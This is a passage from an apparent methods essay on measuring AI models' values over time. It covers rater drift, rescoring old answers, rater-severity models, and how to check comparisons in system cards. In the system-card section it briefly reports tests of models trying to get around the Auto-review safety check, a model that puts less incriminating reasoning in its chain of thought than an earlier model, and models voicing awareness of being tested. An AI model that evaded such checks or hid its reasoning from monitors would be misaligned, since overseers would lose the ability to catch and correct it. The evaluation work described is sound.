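Harder prompts seem the most plausible remaining cause. The recorded features of the prompts explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so they may miss much of what makes a question hard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated that unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole rise. This result depends on the assumption that a complete description of the prompts would explain less than 3% of the variation. If a complete description could explain 10%, the factor would fall to 2.7. The rise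 on easy prompts is therefore better evidence than the factor of 36.

The last row of the table covers 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. A stricter test compares the same voter's verdicts on the same pair more than a month apart. It gives a rise of 2.30 points a month, though it uses only 11,642 votes and its standard error is 0.68.

New voters also became stricter. In August 2024, a person's first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote in May 2023. Since these people had not voted on Arena before, they seem to have formed their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using other AI products. Seeing a strong model once did not make a voter's next verdict harsher, which suggests that standards rise slowly.

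### What the voting records can't settle

"The same voter" here means the same network address. A family, an office or a university can share one, so some of the change within a voter could come from one person taking over from another. The log also omits the text of prompts and answers, so researchers can't use it to reread the answers voters rejected or check whether people asked the same questions in both years. It ends in August 2024, so it doesn't show whether standards have kept rising since then.

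The cause is uncertain as well. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over the same period would fit the votes equally well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu favour adaptation-level theory, an idea from psychology that people judge each thing against a blend of similar things they have experienced.

For a series about values, the main limitation is that Arena voters judged general quality, and people who come to expect more competence won't necessarily expect more honesty. If adaptation-level theory does apply to values, it predicts that raters would become stricter about flattery as assistants became franker, and more tolerant of it as assistants became more flattering, so the series would understate how much the models had changed in either direction. No one has tested this prediction on Arena's votes.

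### Rarer harms, changing criteria and new staff

People can also widen a category when clear examples of it become rare, as Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first of their seven studies, students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Students who saw a steady mix did not change how they judged the dots.

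The effect appeared even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common. The last study is the closest to rating AI answers, because participants played members of an ethics board and reviewed 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

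If raters become stricter over the years, their ratings can understate a new model's improvement. Suppose 10% of an old model's answers are clearly harmful and another 10% are borderline. Raters flag all the clear cases and a fifth of the borderline ones, which gives a rate of 12%. The next model has 5% clear cases and still 10% borderline ones. By the same standard, its rate would be 7%. If raters now flag half of the borderline answers, the rate is 10%, and the improvement appears to be 2 percentage points instead of 5.

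The direction of the error isn't certain, though. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point to a large body of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. If raters missed more violations as violations became rarer, they would exaggerate a model's improvement. Labelling short answers one at a time resembles the dot task, while reading a long transcript for one dishonest sentence is perhaps more like a visual search. Levari's experiments also took place within a single series of judgments (1,000 in the first study and 240 in the last), not over years. In either case, it is a sensible precaution to add known violations from old models to the raters' queue, so that the share of violations stays about the same from year to year. The added answers don't count towards the new model's rate.

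Raters' criteria can also change because people work out what they want by looking at answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop criteria for a model's outputs while grading them. The model's task was to pick out well-known names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted old criteria to suit what the model tended to do. For example, two of them had failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass answers in which most items were proper nouns.

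Adding criteria makes later grades stricter, while the change about proper nouns made them more lenient, so drift could bias a series of grades in either direction. The participants were developers inventing their own criteria in sessions of up to 40 minutes, and trained raters with written guidelines would probably drift less. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. If they are right, the criteria could shift again with each new model. It would help if raters read a mixed sample of old and new answers before the team fixes the criteria for a round. They should then regrade anything they graded while the criteria were still changing.

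Staff turnover and rewritten guidelines are more ordinary causes, and either can make labels stricter or more lenient. The change usually happens on a particular date, so it is easier to spot than a slow rise in expectations. Hiring new raters won't necessarily restore the old standard, as Arena's newcomers show, though paid raters who follow detailed guidelines may rely less on their own standards.

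| Source of drift | Likely change in the raters | Effect on a series that counts violations |
|---|---|---|
| Rising expectations | Stricter | Models look worse, or their improvement looks smaller |
| Violations become rarer | Stricter about borderline answers, or more likely to miss violations in long material | Improvement looks smaller in the first case and larger in the second |
| Criteria change during grading | Stricter if raters add criteria, more lenient if they excuse a model's habits | Either direction, perhaps after each new release |
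| Staff turnover | Depends on who joins and leaves | A jump in either direction when the staff changes |
| Rewritten guidelines | Depends on the new wording | A jump in either direction when the guidelines change |

### Rescoring old answers with current raters

Testing organizations face this problem whenever they reuse an essay question. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) explain in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that an organization then has to check whether its current raters have drifted from the original scoring. It does this by having them rescore essays from the first time the question was used.

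Such checks don't always find drift. In *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*, Li and Brown (2013) had raters of this widely used English test rescore random samples of answers when the same test was given again. The average and spread of the scores were similar both times, and Li and Brown attributed the remaining differences to chance. Trained raters can therefore hold a standard from one test date to another, at least for familiar skills such as speaking and writing English.

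The same procedure works for AI answers.

1. In the first round, have raters score a random sample of answers twice, without seeing the first scores. Save the prompts, the answers, the guidelines and every rater's labels.
2. In each later round, mix old answers in with the new ones at random, without model names or dates.
3. Have the current raters score both sets over the same days and with the same guidelines.
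4. Compare the old answers' new labels with their original labels to see how far the raters have shifted.
5. Compare the new model with the old one using only the current raters' labels.

Mixing the answers matters because a rater's standard can change from day to day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which phrases in research papers they found annoying. The second annotator marked 5.6% of one group of items in the first batch and 10.0% in the next, which was done on a different day. Within each batch, the rate was steady. Because the items appeared in random order, the jump affected all groups of papers alike, so it affected comparisons between groups less than absolute rates. The 80 items that each annotator unknowingly labelled twice were too few to confirm the jump.

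Suppose the first raters flagged 60 of 500 answers from the first model as misleading. Three years later, the current raters flag 70 of 500 answers from the newest model. They also rescore the first model's 500 answers and flag 100.

| | First raters | Current raters |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 12% | 20% |
| Newest model | Unknown | 14% |

The published series would rise from 12% to 14%. But the current raters flag the newest model's answers 6 percentage points less often than the first model's, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The newest model seems less misleading than the first, while the raters became 8 points stricter on the same answers.

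The evaluator can estimate how the first raters would have scored the newest model, just as with a judge that is no longer available. Subtracting the 8-point shift from the newest model's 14% gives 6%. If the current raters instead flag more by a constant factor, the estimate is 14 × 12 / 20 = 8.4%. Both figures are below 12%, but they are only estimates because the first raters did not score the newest model.

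The second scoring from the first round shows how much disagreement is normal, since people don't always agree even with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who scored an AI answer that only repeated the prompt 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. In the example, the two sets of first-round labels and the current round's labels might compare like this.

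| Original label | Answers | Flagged in the first round's second scoring | Flagged by the current raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 440 | 13 | 50 |
| Total | 500 | 61 | 100 |

In the first round, 25 labels changed between the two scorings, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Now 60 labels have changed, 50 of them from acceptable to misleading. The table also shows that the current raters treat the originally flagged answers much as before but object to many more of those that originally passed.

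Donoghue and Sgammato essentially compare the last two columns row by row to avoid false signs of drift when the old answers were picked by their original scores. In their simulations, tests of this kind falsely detected drift only about 2% of the time.

Chatbot Arena carried out a version of the procedure by accident, because it kept old models in use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used those models to subtract the voters' shared shift, which cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction did not work as well for every model. Three of the eighteen corrected models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend. The researchers expect saved answers to work better than frozen models, because the prompts stay the same too.

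Raters may mark saved answers down for looking old, for example because they are shorter than current answers or mention a product that no longer exists. Statements that were true when the answers were saved may also have become false. It is therefore best to choose prompts whose good answers don't depend on the date. Raters from the first round may remember some answers, so someone else should rescore those.

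The other drawback is cost, since half of the labels in the example go to old answers. Rescoring only 250 of the old answers would save money but raise the standard error of the comparison from 2.4 to about 3.0 points. That may be reasonable in ordinary years, with a full rescoring when the staff or the guidelines change.

If one rater's standards have drifted from the others', the team can use the remedies that the Center for Assessment lists for exams, which are retraining the rater, rescoring that person's work and, in the worst case, dismissal. If all the raters have drifted together, the team has only the old labelled answers to retrain them with. Donoghue and Sgammato note that a testing organization may then have to treat a reused question as a different one, or drop it. The equivalent for AI models is to start a new series of scores, but an evaluator who has rescored the old answers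 seldom needs to.

An automated scorer can also help check human raters. In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) evaluated whether an essay-scoring program could help keep the human score scale stable. A fixed open-weight judge could serve the same purpose for human ratings of AI answers. If the judge flags problems at the same rate as before while people flag more, either the people have become stricter or the judge has started to miss problems. Having people rescore old answers helps distinguish the two, because the judge's misses on new answers can't affect human labels on old ones.

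### Estimating each rater's severity

An average can hide raters who are drifting apart. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three native speakers of Setswana who labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral in eight batches. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell by more than 0.32 over the project. It was 0.98 for tweets that they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets that they labelled more than a day apart. (Agreement as high as 0.98 could also mean that they were talking to each other.)

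Averages also depend on who the raters are. Suppose rater A flags 20% of the old model's answers and rater B flags 30%. Rater C then replaces A. B flags 25% of the new model's answers and C flags 40%. The average rises from 25% to 32.5%, even though B, the only rater who scored both models, flagged the new one less often.

Educational testing has a standard tool for this, the many-facet Rasch model, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) credits to Linacre in 1989. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The model describes how likely a rater is to choose one response over the next milder one:

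log [P(response *k*) / P(response *k* − 1)] = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*<sub>k</sub>.

Here *θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how hard it is to agree with the question, *α* is the rater's severity, and *τ*<sub>k</sub> is the height of the step between the two responses. Because the model estimates the comment's hatefulness and the rater's severity separately, a comment doesn't get a high score merely because it went to raters who object easily.

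The word "severity" can mislead, because a rater with a higher *α* in this formula is less likely to call a comment hateful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for ratings of summary quality, where higher responses are favourable, so a higher value means a stricter rater. An evaluator who is counting violations needs to check whether a higher value in the software means a stricter or a more lenient rater before concluding that raters have become stricter.

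For a yes-or-no label, the formula simplifies to *θ* − *α*, the log-odds that a rater flags an answer. If *θ* is 0, a rater with *α* = 0 flags the answer half the time, one with *α* = −1 flags it 73% of the time, and one with *α* = 1 flags it 27% of the time.

Adding 1 to *θ* for all of this year's answers and to *α* for all of this year's raters leaves every probability the same. If this year's raters scored only this year's answers, the data therefore can't show whether the answers got worse or the raters got stricter. Separating the two requires raters or answers that appear in both years. Rater B could provide that link, but only if B's own standard has stayed the same, which is uncertain. Common versions of the model assume that it has, since they treat a rater's severity as unaffected by the order in which the rater works. Old answers are a safer link because they can't change, and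 a returning rater should get a separate severity estimate for each year.

An evaluator could make that link by adapting the method Sachdeva and Boudol used to compare AI models with people as raters. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty at the values from human ratings, then estimated only each AI model's severity on that scale. An evaluator could fix the old answers at their first-round values and estimate the current raters' severity. The original hate speech scale was built up from 70 comments, each with more than 200 ratings, so the shared set can be small if enough people rate it.

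Giving each rater a single severity number is a simplification, because a rater may become stricter only about political flattery, for example. Estimating severity by topic solves this but takes more labels. A team with only three or four raters may not need the severity model if all of them score the same old answers every year, because a table of each person's flag rate shows most of what the model would.

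### When the new standard is the better one

Some changes in raters' standards are improvements. For example, the first raters may not have recognised that an answer can flatter a user by leaving out the weak points of their plan, and later raters may have learned to notice this. Adjusting the new labels to match the old standard would then bring back the first raters' error.

Levari and colleagues take no position on whether it is good or bad for a concept to expand in society at large. They do say that a shopper should start to count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones become scarce, but that a police officer should not start to count jaywalking as assault when violent crime becomes scarce. A series about values can include both kinds of judgment. Whether instructions for a poison are dangerous shouldn't depend on how other models behave, but people may reasonably come to expect more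 frankness once they know that an assistant can provide it.

It also matters whether raters have raised their threshold or become better at noticing flaws. Arena's votes can't distinguish between the two, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest testing raters on answers with known flaws. If current raters find more of these flaws than earlier raters, they are reading more closely, and the early scores probably missed real problems. If they find the same flaws but reject more answers because of them, their threshold has risen.

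Evaluators can report results by both the original and the current standard. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend this for public rankings, since a measure of current satisfaction should reflect what people now want. In the example of misleading answers, the rate fell from 20% to 14% by the current standard and from 12% to between 6% and 8.4% by the original one. Readers who disagree about which standard is right can still agree that the model improved.

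The two standards will sometimes give different results. Suppose the first guidelines counted only false statements as misleading and the new ones also count important omissions. A model that makes fewer false statements but leaves out more will improve by the old standard and get worse by the new one. Both results are correct, and the evaluator should report false statements and omissions separately so that readers can see why they differ.

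When guidelines change, the evaluator can also measure how much of the shift comes from the new wording. A random subset of the current raters scores the old answers with the original guidelines, while the rest use the new ones. If raters originally flagged 12% of those answers, and the first group now flags 15% and the second 20%, then 3 points of the 8-point shift come from the raters and 5 from the new wording. The first group can also score the newest model's answers, which directly measures that model's flag rate under the original guidelines.

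## Checking a published comparison

Developers usually publish a report, often called a system card, with each new model. If the report claims that the new model is more honest or less harmful than the last one, readers can use these questions to check the claim.

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Which exact versions did the developer compare? | A vague or convenient baseline, or a name that now leads to a different model |
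| Did the developer rerun the old model or copy its old score? | Changes in the test or the software that look like changes in the model |
| Which judge scored the answers, and with what instructions? | A judge that favours one model, or a result that nobody can repeat |
| Has the judge or the test changed since the last report? | A stricter or more lenient judge that looks like a worse or better model |
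| Did people check the judge on both models' answers? | A judge that misses more of the new model's violations |
| Did both models run with the same setup? | A difference caused by a system prompt, a safety filter or more reasoning |
| How did the developer choose the prompts? | Prompts picked because the old model failed on them |

### Versions and reruns

A report's summary can leave the baseline vague. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", but doesn't name the earlier models in that sentence. A reader has to look for them in the detailed results.

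A report may also use different baselines for different claims. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but compares its alignment risk with that of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Someone replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 still needs to know how those two models compare on alignment risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI launched. The reference model in a long series may therefore have changed while keeping the same name.

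OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It is therefore safer to compare figures within one table than across cards from different years.

Even two figures in the same card may not be comparable. One of OpenAI's tests measures how often a model tries to get around Auto-review, a safety check that can block its commands. The main text gives a rate of 5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added results from a slightly updated version of the test, in which the rate was 7.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.3% for a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The two models are 3 percentage points apart on the updated test, but comparing Luna's 4.3% with Sol's earlier 5% would make them look nearly equal.

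Copying a score from another organization is riskier still. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8. The scores came from different evaluation software.

### What OpenAI discloses about each test

OpenAI gives different details for different tests, so a reader has to check each claim separately.

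| Test in the Astra card | Older model | Judge | Limit on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult safety requests | The latest versions of several models | Not named with the results | OpenAI advises against comparing scores with earlier cards |
| Simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol, run on the same 54,218 tasks | "Our monitor" | OpenAI now tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from 6 |
| Getting around Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not named with the results | OpenAI later updated the test |
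| Reasoning about being graded or monitored | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Thinking | OpenAI warns that its training figures may not match earlier cards |
| Awareness of being tested, measured by Apollo Research | GPT-5.5 | Not named in OpenAI's summary | Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning |

The simulated coding work is the best-designed comparison in the table. OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had both models write that turn. Both models got the same tasks, so neither had easier work.

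The judge is the weaker part of the comparison. An outsider can't tell from "our monitor" which model did the scoring, or whether the same model produced the previous card's figures. Even the name "GPT-5.4 Thinking" is less exact than a dated snapshot, although OpenAI publishes some of the instructions it gave that judge.

The increase from 6 to 11 categories could by itself raise the number of flags, so the new totals can't be compared directly with the total in an earlier card. It doesn't distort the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the same monitor scored both.

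### Whether people checked the judge

In the simulated coding work, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. Because OpenAI gives the counts as well as the percentage change, readers can check whether chance could explain the gap. If the flags are independent, the difference of 39 has a standard error of about √(73 + 34), or 10, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

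A change in what the monitor catches is harder to rule out. OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Elsewhere in the card, it reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The monitor may therefore miss a larger share of Astra's violations than of Sol's, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

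For this to explain the whole fall, the monitor would have to be less than half as sensitive to Astra's violations as to GPT-5.6 Sol's (34 / 73 is 47%). That seems like a large difference, especially as OpenAI says that many highly destructive actions are recognizable without the reasoning. But the alignment section gives no error rates for the monitor and describes no check against human labels. A few hundred human labels on each model's unflagged turns wouldn't show whether the monitor's sensitivity differed that much, because serious violations are so rare. People would need to review turns chosen for their risky actions, whether or not the monitor had flagged them.

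When a developer does report that a judge agrees with human labels, it matters where the labels came from. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that benchmark builders often copy labels from older benchmarks along with their mistakes. They looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% appeared to be mislabelled. (An AI model combined several other models' opinions to decide which labels were wrong, so this figure isn't a purely human check.)

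They also found one scoring model that agreed with 78% of the apparently wrong labels on preference benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such tests. A very high agreement rate on a public benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that a judge is reliable than the same rate on new answers labelled by people for the comparison.

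### Setup and choice of prompts

A small difference in setup can change the size of a measured improvement. OpenAI tested how often models caused harmful side effects in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for confirmation. Without the policy, the rates were 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra, a gap of 15.4 points. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a gap of 5 points. OpenAI published both results. The first alone would have been accurate about the models without the policy, but would have misled readers about how much improvement users would notice.

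The models' reasoning settings have to match too. Apollo found that, at the same setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7%. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at its maximum setting, but OpenAI's summary doesn't include a GPT-5.5 figure for that setting, so only the first two rates can be compared fairly.

Safety filters can also differ between products built on the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards. Anyone reading a refusal rate for Fable 5.1 needs to know whether the extra safeguards were on.

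The choice of prompts can favour the new model even when everything else matches. OpenAI built its test of difficult safety requests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, but choosing prompts this way can also affect the comparison between old and new models.

If two models each mishandle 10% of requests and their failures are unrelated, a test built only from requests the old model mishandled would show the old model failing on nearly all of them and the new one on about 10%, although neither is better. Real models from one developer share many failures, so the bias would be smaller. A random sample of requests, or one that includes each model's failures in equal numbers, avoids most of this bias.

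### Corrections after publication

Developers sometimes correct a card after publishing it, so a reader should save a dated copy and check the list of changes. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Anyone who quoted those scores before then may have the wrong figures.

Anthropic's corrections to its system cards show how much a short description can matter to someone repeating a test. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it changed the name of a test from OSWorld to OSWorld-Verified. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, it replaced a chart of scores on a public set of puzzles with scores on a set that is not fully public. All three corrections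 concern capability tests, but the same mistakes could occur in an honesty test.

A card's length is a poor guide to how well it answers these questions. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. A longer card has more room for details, but a short one that includes the judge's snapshot name and instructions would be easier to check than a long one that omits both. A summary alone is rarely enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens with the same text as the Astra card, but the warnings about comparing scores are in the Astra card's later sections.

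### Standard records

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results, mostly from general benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the records lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the length limit. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these details and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. Some details may have been lost when people copied results into the database, so these figures probably overstate how much the original reports leave out.

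Outside checks are also scarce. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

Much of that data comes from Every Eval Ever, a public database with a standard format for evaluation results. In the format Batzner and colleagues describe, each record lists who ran the test, which model they tested, the settings and the scores. An optional second file holds every prompt and answer, so someone could rescore an old model's answers with a new judge. Nobody can edit a record after the database accepts it, so errors get a separate correction or retraction. When two sources disagree, the database keeps both results.

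The format has an optional block for AI judges, but no separate field for the judge's version. In version 0.2.0 of the format, the block must contain the judge's name, an identifier and the scoring prompt. The identifier can be a dated snapshot, but an alias is also valid. Other fields hold the version of the software that runs the judge and a human score for comparison, but no field shows how often the judge agrees with people.

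The block is also easy to leave empty. One of the project's conversion programs fills it in only if the original log contains both the judge and its instructions. Details about the tested models are often missing too. The service that ran the model is unreported or unknown for more than 98% of the runs in the database.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for evaluations that use AI judges, covers more of what a comparison over time needs. It has entries for the judge's version, settings and date of access, how the researchers tested it, and plans for maintaining or retiring it. Its weakness is that people have to fill it in. Reuel and colleagues, who prefer to collect details automatically, note that few developers have adopted similar forms in the past. Evaluation software could record the judge's snapshot and the date of each request without extra work, so adding both to the Every Eval Ever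 format as required fields seems more promising.

### An adequate report

An adequate comparison can be written up in two paragraphs, with the answers and labels attached. In this invented example, the estimated improvement is about a third smaller after the human check than it was from the judge's scores alone, and the report gives both figures.

> Assistant 5 gave fewer misleading answers than Assistant 4. Before running either model, the evaluators drew 2,000 prompts at random from a month of user questions. From 3 to 7 September 2026, they sent these prompts to assistant-5-2026-09-01 and assistant-4-2025-09-01, with the same system prompt, length limit and temperature, and no added safety filters. Judge B (open weights, version 2.1, instructions attached) flagged 12.0% of Assistant 4's answers and 7.0% of Assistant 5's. Raters who had not seen these verdicts labelled all the flagged answers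 and 400 passed answers from each model. They confirmed 90% of the flags for each model. Among the passed answers, they found 12 misleading ones from Assistant 4 and 16 from Assistant 5. The corrected rates are 13.4% and 10.0%, a fall of 3.4 points (95% range 0.6 to 6.3). Judge B replaced Judge A this year. Judge A flagged 10.0% of the same answers from Assistant 4 and 6.0% of those from Assistant 5, which is also a fall. The 2025 report used Judge A, so its figures are not comparable with Judge B's. Before the test began, the evaluators also chose Assistant 1, the first version, as a long-term baseline. On 500 prompts kept from the first round, Judge B flagged 15% of Assistant 1's stored answers, 12% of Assistant 4's and 8% of Assistant 5's. Raters have not checked these three figures. All prompts, complete replies, verdicts and human labels are attached.
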